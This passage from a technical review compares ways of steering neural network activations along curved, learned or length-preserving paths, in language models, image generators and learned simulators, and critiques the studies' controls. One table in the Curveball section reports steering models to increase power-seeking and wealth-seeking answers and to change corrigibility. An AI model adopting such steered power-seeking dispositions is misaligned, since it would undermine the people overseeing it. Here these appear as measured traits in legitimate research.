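Steering along the curve had about a third of the energy of steering along the straight path on every task. The absolute difference was small on weekdays, where dividing the energies by 50 gives an average overlap with natural outputs of about 98% for the straight path and 99% for the curve. On ages, the overlap was 76% and 90%. The measure also doesn't penalise jumps, because an output that switches suddenly from a typical Monday distribution to a typical Thursday one stays close to the natural curve throughout.

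Whether the outputs count as natural also depends on the fitted curve, which passes through interpolated mixtures of neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues found that natural activations are rare between weekdays, so the experiment shows that following the curve gives orderly outputs even there.

The two methods also changed different amounts of the activation, which weakens the comparison. Curved steering changed only the 64 main PCA components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Straight steering replaced the entire activation with a mixture of two averages, which discards everything specific to the prompt. This could account for some of the difference in energy. Testing a straight path within the same 64 components would have separated this effect from that of the path's shape.

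### Working backwards from natural outputs

The reverse experiment was a search for activations that would produce a chosen path along the curve of natural outputs. The search started from a straight line and didn't use the activation curve, so its target didn't require the resulting activations to follow a bent path.

The curve still explained more of the variation in the activations found than the straight line did: 77% compared with 42% for weekdays, 75% with 32% for months, 78% with 23% for letters, and 47% with 24% for ages. This is stronger evidence of a link between activation geometry and behaviour than the correlations are, because the researchers specified only the outputs.

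For the three tasks other than weekdays, the search included a small penalty that kept the activations' lengths close to those of the endpoints. A straight line between two points on a ring around the origin passes closer to the origin than the points themselves, so this penalty can itself push a path outwards into an arc. The weekday result doesn't have this problem. The researchers added the penalty to keep the search from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut", which suggests that very long activations can also produce natural-looking outputs, and that staying on the curve may not be the only way to get them.

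### A learned map and a simulated car

The order of weekdays and months appears throughout the model's training data. To test a geometry the model could only have learned from the prompt, the researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and prompted the model with 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. With enough of this text, the model predicts words that neighbour the current one on the grid, and its activations take on the grid's layout.

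The researchers fitted a two-dimensional surface to these activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted position in that direction and left the other coordinate almost unchanged. Steering in a straight line made the predicted position jump between distant squares. Distances along the activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a cylinder with 81 positions, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

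They also trained a small network to predict video frames from Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They fitted a curve to the image encoder's activations, ordered by the car's position. Steering along this curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the generated frames. Steering in a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to the destination.

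Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with those along the output curve, compared with only 0.06 for straight-line distances. The "output" here is a set of probabilities for the car's position rather than the video. These probabilities were calculated from the distance between an activation and points on the fitted activation curve, so the high correlation partly follows from how the output was defined. The generated frames are better evidence because they come from the network's own decoder.

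All these experiments use concepts with a known structure. The researchers supplied the order of the averages for letters and ages, and the true coordinates for the grid. For weekdays and months, they read the order from the activations' positions around the ring but specified a closed curve. Nobody has such coordinates for refusal or sycophancy, which may not lie on a simple curve. The language experiments measure only the next token, so they don't test whether a whole reply stays fluent.

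### Learning the geometry without labels

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* removes some of this supervision. Its method trains an encoder $\varphi$ on activations from many prompts, so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the difference between the model's outputs:

$$\lVert\varphi(h_i)-\varphi(h_j)\rVert \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left\lVert\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p_j}\right\rVert$$

The researchers then search for the shortest path between two activations, measuring length mainly by how far the encoded activation moves. Changes that barely affect the output add very little to the length. The researchers list the possible answers, such as the seven days, but don't label the prompts or specify that weekdays form a ring.

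The method was tested on the same four tasks, in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The straight path and the fitted curve end at the same average activation, so they share the second-to-last column.

| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, fitted curve | Energy, learned path | Target probability, straight or fitted curve | Target probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
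| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The learned path made the target answer more likely on every task. It had the lowest energy on weekdays and months, but the highest on letters and ages. The researchers suggest that the other methods look natural on the larger tasks because they hardly steer. A path that never leaves its starting point can score very well on naturalness energy, so this metric has to be reported with a measure of steering success.

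The fitted curve lost its advantage from the original experiment when both it and the straight path changed only the 64 main components. Their energies were then nearly equal. This supports the suspicion that the original comparison depended partly on how much of the activation each method replaced. However, this isn't a clean replication, because it used a different version of the model, and for weekdays only about 4% of the points on either path made a day the most likely next token.

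The learned path had an advantage because it replaced all 4,096 dimensions, while the straight path stayed within the 64 components. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* acknowledges that this makes the main comparison unequal. Encoders trained within the 64 components did not steer better than the straight path in any of the 22 combinations of encoder and task tested. The paper does not test a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions, so the learned path's gains on weekdays and months could come from replacing the whole activation rather than from the learned geometry.

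One check in the weekday experiment supports the encoder itself. The researchers used the layers above the edit to calculate exactly how each change in activation would alter the output, then searched for the shortest path again. The new path differed from the learned one by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. But two paths that both stay close to the straight line would also agree this well, so the same control would help here.

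### Testing curvature directly

Raval and colleagues ran a more controlled test of their method, Curveball steering, by varying the curvature and keeping everything else simple. The method uses kernel PCA, which, unlike ordinary PCA, first applies a function to the activations, here a polynomial of degree 2 or 3. A straight line in the new space can then correspond to a curve in the original one.

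Curveball maps an activation $x$ into the new space with a function $\phi$, adds a steering vector $\hat{z}$ there and maps the result back:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(x)+\alpha\hat{z}\big) + \big(x-\phi^{-1}(\phi(x))\big)$$

The inverse is only approximate, so mapping an activation forward and back loses part of it even without steering. The last term restores that part, much as adding back the error term does for an SAE.

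For the artificial test, Raval and colleagues placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere and embedded it in 512 dimensions. The sphere's radius was $10/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a curvature setting. When $\kappa$ was below 2, Curveball and straight steering performed about equally well. When it was above 10, Curveball ended about three times closer to the nearest original points than straight steering did. Across all settings, Curveball got at least as close to the target class as straight steering in 72.9% of cases.

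Raising the curvature also shrank the dataset, while the steering strengths stayed between 0 and 20. At $\kappa=8$, the sphere's radius is 1.25, so a straight edit of length 20 is 16 times the radius. An edit that long would overshoot a flat patch of the same size too. The same $\alpha$ represents different distances for the two methods, because Curveball applies it in the transformed space. To isolate curvature, the test would have to keep the distance between the classes fixed and compare edits that move equally far towards the target.

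The results on language models were mixed. For four traits, Raval and colleagues measured the percentage-point rise in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the trait. For the other four, a judge rated open-ended replies from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
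| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball increased the trait more in ten of the sixteen comparisons and less in five. A nonlinear path can sometimes produce much more of a trait, but not reliably. The comparisons don't include fluency scores, so it is unclear whether following a curve preserves quality when the trait is equally strong.

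Curveball may help partly because it adapts to each activation. Raval and colleagues clustered the negative examples in the corrigibility data and found that the best straight direction differed considerably between clusters. Several straight vectors, one for each region, might capture much of the same benefit.

### Keeping the activation's length

The simplest constraint is to keep an activation at its usual length. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the last token's activation in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within a layer, the standard deviation was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the average length, so they treat natural activations as lying on a sphere. Their method, COBRAS, changes only an activation's direction and restores its original length afterwards.

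An ordinary edit that adds a perpendicular vector as long as the activation rotates the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. Restoring the original length leaves the angle unchanged. It would barely affect what the next layer computes, since that layer normalises its input. But every later layer adds its output to the residual stream, and these outputs change the stream's direction less when the stream is longer. Restoring the length removes this side effect.

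However, an activation with a typical length can still be unnatural, because natural activations presumably occupy only a small part of the sphere of vectors with that length. Heimersheim and Mendel's rotation experiment, described earlier, kept the length fixed, but GPT-2's predictions still changed once the rotation passed about 40 degrees.

COBRAS uses examples with and without the desired behaviour to decide where on the sphere to move. It treats steering as a Schrödinger bridge, the most likely way for a cloud of randomly diffusing particles to get from one given distribution to another. In practice, it starts by giving each pair of an undesired example $h_j^-$ and a desired example $h_i^+$ a weight that falls with the angle $d$ between them:

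$$w_{ji} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d(h_j^-,h_i^+)^2}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

It then rescales the weights until each undesired example has the same total, and so does each desired one. During generation, these weights and the current activation's distance from the examples determine a direction $v$, which points towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones. COBRAS takes several small steps around the sphere and recalculates $v$ after each:

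$$x_{k+1} = \cos(\Delta)\,x_k + \sin(\Delta)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The step size $\Delta$ is smaller for activations that already resemble the desired examples. It also shrinks when a prompt's activation is unlike the examples, and reaches zero if the activation resembles the examples less than that of every prompt in a reference set. Dalili and colleagues call this second reduction the support gate.

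On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, COBRAS had the best combined score for truth and informativeness in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score from 43.0% to 68.1%, compared with 63.5% for the next-best method. In the other three models, it led by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

The detoxification results are more useful for judging the length constraint because they include perplexity. SphericalSteer, an earlier method, also preserves length, while CAA doesn't. Each cell gives toxicity, then perplexity, and lower is better for both.

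| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.255; 15.4 | 0.207; 18.5 | 0.218; 18.6 | 0.194; 22.2 |
| CAA | 0.076; 75.6 | 0.167; 18.9 | 0.152; 19.6 | 0.119; 28.2 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.147; 21.5 | 0.099; 21.3 | 0.123; 23.0 | 0.129; 68.5 |
| COBRAS | 0.138; 15.3 | 0.096; 20.6 | 0.107; 20.1 | 0.114; 23.8 |

In Qwen, SphericalSteer roughly tripled perplexity, while CAA reduced toxicity slightly more and raised perplexity much less, so keeping the activation's length fixed doesn't guarantee fluent text. In Falcon, CAA had by far the highest perplexity but also reduced toxicity the most, so the methods aren't being compared at the same level of toxicity reduction. COBRAS did well on both measures in every model, and its choice of direction probably explains at least part of this.

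Dalili and colleagues tested the geometry more directly by replacing COBRAS's spherical calculations with straight-line ones in Llama 3.1 8B. Performance fell on both TruthfulQA and unrelated tasks. This supports the spherical version, though they caution that the spherical assumption may not hold in every layer or architecture.

After being fitted on TruthfulQA, COBRAS also kept scores on MMLU and the maths test GSM8K close to those of the unsteered model. Its gate explains much of this. With a simpler gate added, CAA, SphericalSteer and another method also scored close to the unsteered model on both tests, though the gate lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points. A gate protects unrelated abilities by reducing or switching off the edit, so these results are weak evidence of whether an edited activation stays natural.

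### The missing comparison with sparse edits

Only Luo and colleagues in this group repaired SAE edits. The experiments with fitted curves, learned paths, Curveball and COBRAS compare their methods only with methods that don't use an SAE, such as dense steering. These comparisons can show that one path works better than another, but not whether SAE features stay closer to natural activations than dense vectors do.

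SAEs tend to tile a curve with many features, so a researcher could use the weekday task to compare three ways of moving an activation from Monday to Thursday: clamping the Thursday feature, adding a dense vector, and changing all the weekday features together so that the activation follows the curve. Each edit should keep the same part of the original activation and give Thursday the same probability. Differences in the rest of the output would then show how much the way the activation is moved matters, and whether sparse edits need a different repair from dense ones.

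## Image generators and learned simulators

When steering changes one word of a reply, every later word may change too, so it is hard to tell which differences are side effects. This is easier with image generators, because a researcher can run the generator twice with the same prompt and random noise, and edit one region in the second run. Any difference outside that region is a side effect. Learned simulators allow a stricter test, because an ordinary simulator can calculate exactly what the output should be after the edit.

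### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most image generators are diffusion models, the type of model that Luo and colleagues used to repair activations. In an image generator, the network also takes the prompt as input at each step, then estimates the noise in the image and removes part of it. Ordinary models take 20 or more steps, while some faster versions need only one to four. The same network runs at every step, so researchers usually repeat an edit at each one. The early steps mostly determine the layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

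Inside the network, each image patch has its own activation. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and the image network attends to these vectors. Researchers can train an SAE on the patch activations or on the text encoder's output.

### Adding a feature under a mask

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, took the first approach with SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator. Eleven of its transformer blocks read the prompt. Surkov and colleagues removed each block's contribution in turn and trained SAEs on the four blocks that affected the picture most. Each block adds an update to the residual stream at every position in a 16-by-16 grid, and the SAEs learned to reconstruct these updates. To steer, they add a feature's decoder direction $d_f$ under a mask:

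$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij}\, d_f$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the block's update at row $i$ and column $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. Since the block adds its update to the residual stream, this is the edit $x' = x + \alpha d_f$ applied only to some patches. The mask limits where the edit enters the network, but its effects can still spread because later attention layers move information between patches and the next denoising step starts from the changed image.

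Features learned from one-step generation also worked in the full SDXL model, which takes about 25 steps. Editing from the first of these steps changed the picture heavily, while starting later preserved more of it. Features from a block that mainly controls style took effect later than those from a block that controls composition.

The full model adds a complication called classifier-free guidance. At each step it runs the network once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

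$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}})$$

The guidance scale $w$ is usually well above 1. Suppose adding the feature shifts either estimate by $\delta$ and subtracting it shifts the estimate by $-\delta$. The total effect then depends on which runs the researcher edits.

| Where the feature goes | Shift in $\hat{\varepsilon}$ | With $w=5$ |
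|---|---|---|
| Added to both runs | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Added only to the run with the prompt | $w\delta$ | $5\delta$ |
| Added to the run with the prompt, subtracted from the other | $(2w-1)\delta$ | $9\delta$ |

Surkov and colleagues found the same order with a feature for tiger texture. When they added it to both runs, the texture was invisible even at twice the strength that worked in the other two cases. Adding it to one run and subtracting it from the other worked best. They say the effects in the two runs inhibit each other. In this simplified calculation, the edit still has an effect, but guidance amplifies the prompt without amplifying the edit. A steering strength reported for a guided model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the guidance scale and which runs were edited.

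To compare SAE features with dense steering, Surkov and colleagues generated 296 pairs of images, each from the same noise but slightly different prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. They transferred features from the pig's region into the bunny image and removed some of the bunny's own. The dense baseline transferred the whole update instead of selected features. For a given amount of visible change, the SAE edits matched the new prompt better in eight of nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere in the image instead of disappearing.

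The dense baseline was still highly effective, and SAE edits approached it as they included more features. The SAE's advantage was apparently that it could transfer part of the difference between two images and leave the rest. But the measure of visible change covered the whole image, so it counted side effects along with the intended change.

### Gains inside the region and changes outside it

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately while steering diffusion transformers, image generators that use a transformer throughout. A user types a phrase such as "red dress", and the method finds one SAE feature that matches it.

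To make the features searchable, Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 images and found the 64 that activated each feature most. They cropped the most active patch from each image and passed the patches through SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. They then represented each feature by the weighted average of its patch vectors. For the query "red dress", direct search picks the feature whose average is closest to the query's vector. This can return a feature for dresses in general, so contrastive search first subtracts the vector for "dress".

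The edit adds the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation $h_{t,p}$ of each patch $p$ at each denoising step $t$:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat{d}_f$$

$R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at that step, so $\rho$ is the edit's length relative to a typical activation. Xu and colleagues tried ten values of $\rho$ from 0.05 to 1.5.

The experiment covered 1,000 cases and 100 concepts, with 15 SAEs for each generator. The gain is the increase in similarity between the edited region and the phrase, as measured by SigLIP 2. The change outside is a standard measure of perceptual difference, applied only to the rest of the image. The table gives the gain followed by the change outside, both multiplied by 1,000. The SAE results are averages over the 15 SAEs. SANA-Sprint is a one-step version of SANA.

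| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, direct search | 21.8; 161 | 17.9; 58 | 19.8; 222 |
| SAE feature, contrastive search | 30.6; 160 | 19.9; 52 | 28.4; 239 |
| Dense vector | 38.8; 147 | 29.0; 60 | 34.8; 219 |
| Rewritten prompt, no steering | 37.9; 393 | 36.4; 290 | 39.3; 421 |

Contrastive search gave a larger gain than direct search with every SAE in every generator. The best SAE for each generator reached 78% to 86% of the dense vector's gain. Masked steering preserved the surroundings much better than rewriting the prompt.

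The better search, contrastive search, did not consistently improve preservation. It caused less change outside the target than direct search for 14 of 15 SAEs in Nitro, but for only 8 of 15 in SANA-Sprint and none in SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the searches choose features by the images that activate them, while side effects depend on how the decoder direction affects later layers. Arad and colleagues made the same distinction between input and output features in language models.

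These results provide no evidence that sparse edits are more local than dense ones. In all three generators, the dense vector caused less change outside for each unit of gain inside. But the dense vector had a large advantage because Xu and colleagues built it separately for each case, using activations from an image that already showed the target, whereas the SAE method used only the phrase.

The benchmark uses the steering strength with the largest gain in each case, however much the surroundings change, which may exaggerate the side effects of both methods. In one red-dress example, doubling $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no extra gain but nearly doubled the change in the surroundings. The gains may also be inflated, because SigLIP 2 is used both to select the feature and strength and to score the result. The best of ten noisy scores would tend to be positive even for a useless direction,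 and the benchmark's main table doesn't include a random direction for comparison.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues suppressed artistic styles such as mosaic by reversing the sign of one feature wherever it was strongly active. This removed the style in 54% of SANA-Sprint images and 44% of Nitro images, while at least 90% of other styles and objects remained recognisable. Applying the rule for a different style removed the target style in only 3.5% and 1.2% of images, respectively. This control is weaker than it looks, because the other style's feature may seldom be active enough to trigger an edit.

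The study also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are inactive and therefore useless for steering. Of the 150 SAEs in the study, one for an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features had been active in the last stretch of training.

### Editing the prompt's vectors

Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, left the image network alone and edited the text encoder's output. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the final vectors of T5, a text encoder that several image generators share. To make a woman in a picture laugh, they change only the vector for the word "woman":

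$$e' = \hat{x}\big(z(e) + \omega\, c\big)$$

Here $z(e)$ contains the feature values for the word's vector $e$, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's decoder, $c$ contains the amounts to add to a few features, and $\omega$ is the strength. To find $c$, Kamenetsky and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts, such as "man eating cake" and "happy man eating cake". They kept the features that increased most from the first prompt to the second, then extracted the main direction the pairs shared.

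The method omits the SAE's error term, so setting $\omega=0$ gives the image network a reconstruction of the original vector, although Kamenetsky and colleagues write that it gives the original vector itself.

*SAEdit* also increases the strength of the edit during generation, so that the early steps can set the layout almost undisturbed. Making a woman look angry also changed her hair colour, necklace and dress unless this schedule was used. In a user study with 390 pairwise comparisons, participants preferred *SAEdit*'s results to those of four other methods in 70% to 93% of cases. None of the four was a dense edit to the same text vectors. The paper does show two examples of such an edit, one of which was too weak, while the other changed unrelated parts of the scene.

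Some edits changed more than intended. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green turned it into a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the SAE can't separate concepts that are linked in the generator itself. The fault could also lie in the image network, which may draw a man even when the text vector correctly represents a bearded woman. Generating an image from the plain prompt "a woman with a beard" would help distinguish these explanations.

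In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) also steer an image generator, Stable Diffusion, through SAE features of its text encoder. They present this as a complement to SAEs inside the image network, because steering through the text encoder works at the level of meaning.

An edit to image activations can target any region, including one the prompt never mentions, but it needs a mask and an SAE that suits the generator. An edit to a word's vector needs no mask, and Kamenetsky and colleagues used the same directions in two generators, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. However, it relies on the image network to connect the word with the right part of the picture. Either edit can give the image network an input unlike any it received in training. The published results don't show which kind of edit causes fewer side effects,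 because the studies used different generators, edits and measures.

### Setting the state of a simulator

People can judge whether a dress looks red, but they have no single correct picture to compare it with. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) avoids this problem by using worlds simple enough to calculate. In Rayworld, two discs move in straight lines across a flat space, and an observer sees them through a fan of 128 rays, so each frame is a row of 128 brightness values. A transformer with 25 million parameters learns to predict the next frame from the earlier ones, without receiving the discs' positions.

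The test moves one disc to a new place by editing the transformer's activations. The real simulator makes the same move and calculates two correct frames, one with the edit and one without. Let $r_1$ be the prediction's distance from the frame with the edit and $r_0$ its distance from the frame without it, both measured only on the rays that should change. The Edit Index is then:

$$I = \frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_0 + r_1}$$

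The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it matches the unedited one. At +0.59, the prediction is about four times closer to the edited frame than to the unedited one. A second measure, Edit Fidelity, is the fraction by which the edit reduces the error over the whole frame. It is 1 for a perfect result and 0 if the edit is no better than doing nothing.

The first editor starts with a linear probe that reads the discs' state $s$ from the activation $h$. It then makes the smallest change that moves the probe's reading towards the target state $s^*$:

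$$h' = h + \alpha W^{+}\big(s^* - (Wh+b)\big)$$

$W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant, and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, which converts a change in the reading back into a change in the activation. With $\alpha=1$, the probe's reading exactly matches the target state. Brodjian and colleagues also tried the directions in which the average activation moves as the state changes, which generalises the difference-of-means method.

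The second editor, the inverse map, is a small network trained to predict the activation from the state. To make an edit, it predicts the activation for the target state and overwrites the entire activation at one layer with that prediction. Both editors learned only from ordinary pairs of states and activations, not from examples of edits. The table shows their results in the standard version of Rayworld, along with two comparisons.

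| Edit | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear edit | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average of activations from the ten most similar states | +0.33 | 0.24 |
| Inverse map | +0.59 | 0.66 |
| Real activation from a run with the disc in its new place | +0.91 | 0.84 |

The linear edit had a fidelity of only 0.02, which means that it introduced about as much error as it removed. Its index near 0 therefore doesn't show that it moved the disc halfway, since a prediction exactly halfway between the two frames, and correct everywhere else, would have a fidelity of about 0.5. The selection rule contributed to the low fidelity because it favoured the highest index among settings that did no overall harm. When Brodjian and colleagues instead chose the probe edit with the highest fidelity, its index was −0.45 and its fidelity only 0.13.

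The activation in the last row comes from an ordinary run, which supports the idea that natural activations work best. But the linear edits seem to fail more because of their direction than because of how far they move the activation. At $\alpha=1$, the edit is the smallest that changes the probe's output to the new position, yet the predicted frame hardly changes. The later layers evidently don't rely on the directions that the probe uses.

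The transformer seems to shift its recent frames and gradually turn them into a picture of the next one. Brodjian and colleagues think it never settles on a compact description of where the discs are. The inverse map writes an approximate version of the unfinished picture. It explains only about 34% of the variance in the activations, so its output only roughly matches a natural activation. It also replaces the whole activation, while the linear edits leave most of the old information in place. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of a curved path over a straight one. The weekday experiments had the same problem.

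Linear edits can work well in other settings. In the same study, a transformer trained on the board game Othello learned to predict legal moves. Using a linear probe to change the colour of one piece gave an index of +0.82, about the same as the inverse map's +0.81. Removing the rule that captured pieces change colour lowered the linear edit's index to −0.95, although the probe could still read the board perfectly. In that version every square always holds the same colour, so the transformer does not need to represent colour separately.

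Training can make a model easier to steer. In a version of Rayworld with eight rays, Brodjian and colleagues made the transformer summarise the world before it received the viewpoint of the next frame. The summary then had to include information useful for any viewpoint, and the linear edit's index rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the transformer had access to all the earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint.

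Even successful edits to standard Rayworld lasted only briefly. In one set of cases, the inverse map's index was +0.61 for the edited frame and −0.63 for the next, because the transformer had read the original frames again and these outweighed the single edited prediction. Making the edit last required rewriting the earlier frames to match the new position.

### The same errors with a different decoder

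A network's response to an unnatural activation also depends on its training. *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a two-part image generator. A diffusion model generates a latent, a compact description of an image, and a decoder turns it into pixels. The decoder trains on exact latents computed from real images, but the diffusion model's latents contain small errors, which the decoder may magnify.

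For a small error $\delta$ in a latent $z$, the average squared error in the pixels is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(z+\delta)-D(z)\rVert^2 \approx \text{tr}(G\,C), \qquad G = J^\top J.$$

Here $J$ describes how the output of the decoder $D$ changes with each coordinate of the latent. $G$ therefore measures the decoder's sensitivity in each direction, while $C$ measures the typical size of errors in each direction. Suppose the decoder magnifies one latent direction eightfold and preserves the scale of another. An error of 0.1 along the first direction then changes the image by 0.8, while the same error along the second changes it by 0.1, although both latents are equally far from the correct one.

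The latents in this study were averages over 23 layers of an image-recognition network. Du and colleagues trained a second decoder on averages over random subsets of those layers, so that it learned to tolerate differences between them. Given the same 50,000 generated latents, the standard decoder produced images with a Fréchet distance of 3.01 from real images, and the second decoder's images had a distance of 2.21 (lower is better). The damage therefore depends on the network that receives the latents, as well as on how far they are off the manifold.

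The tolerant decoder's advantage was limited to imperfect latents. With exact latents, its Fréchet distance was worse than the standard decoder's (0.42 against 0.18).

The diffusion model produced these errors without any steering towards a concept. If the same reasoning applies to steering, training the later layers on slightly altered activations could make a model more tolerant of edits. In related work, Castillo and colleagues trained a language model to use control signals from the start. However, tolerance may extend only to the kinds of error included in training. When Du and colleagues used guidance to generate the latents, both decoders scored 1.25. They explain that guidance brings the latents closer to natural ones, and that the remaining errors mostly lie in directions for which the second decoder had learned no extra tolerance.
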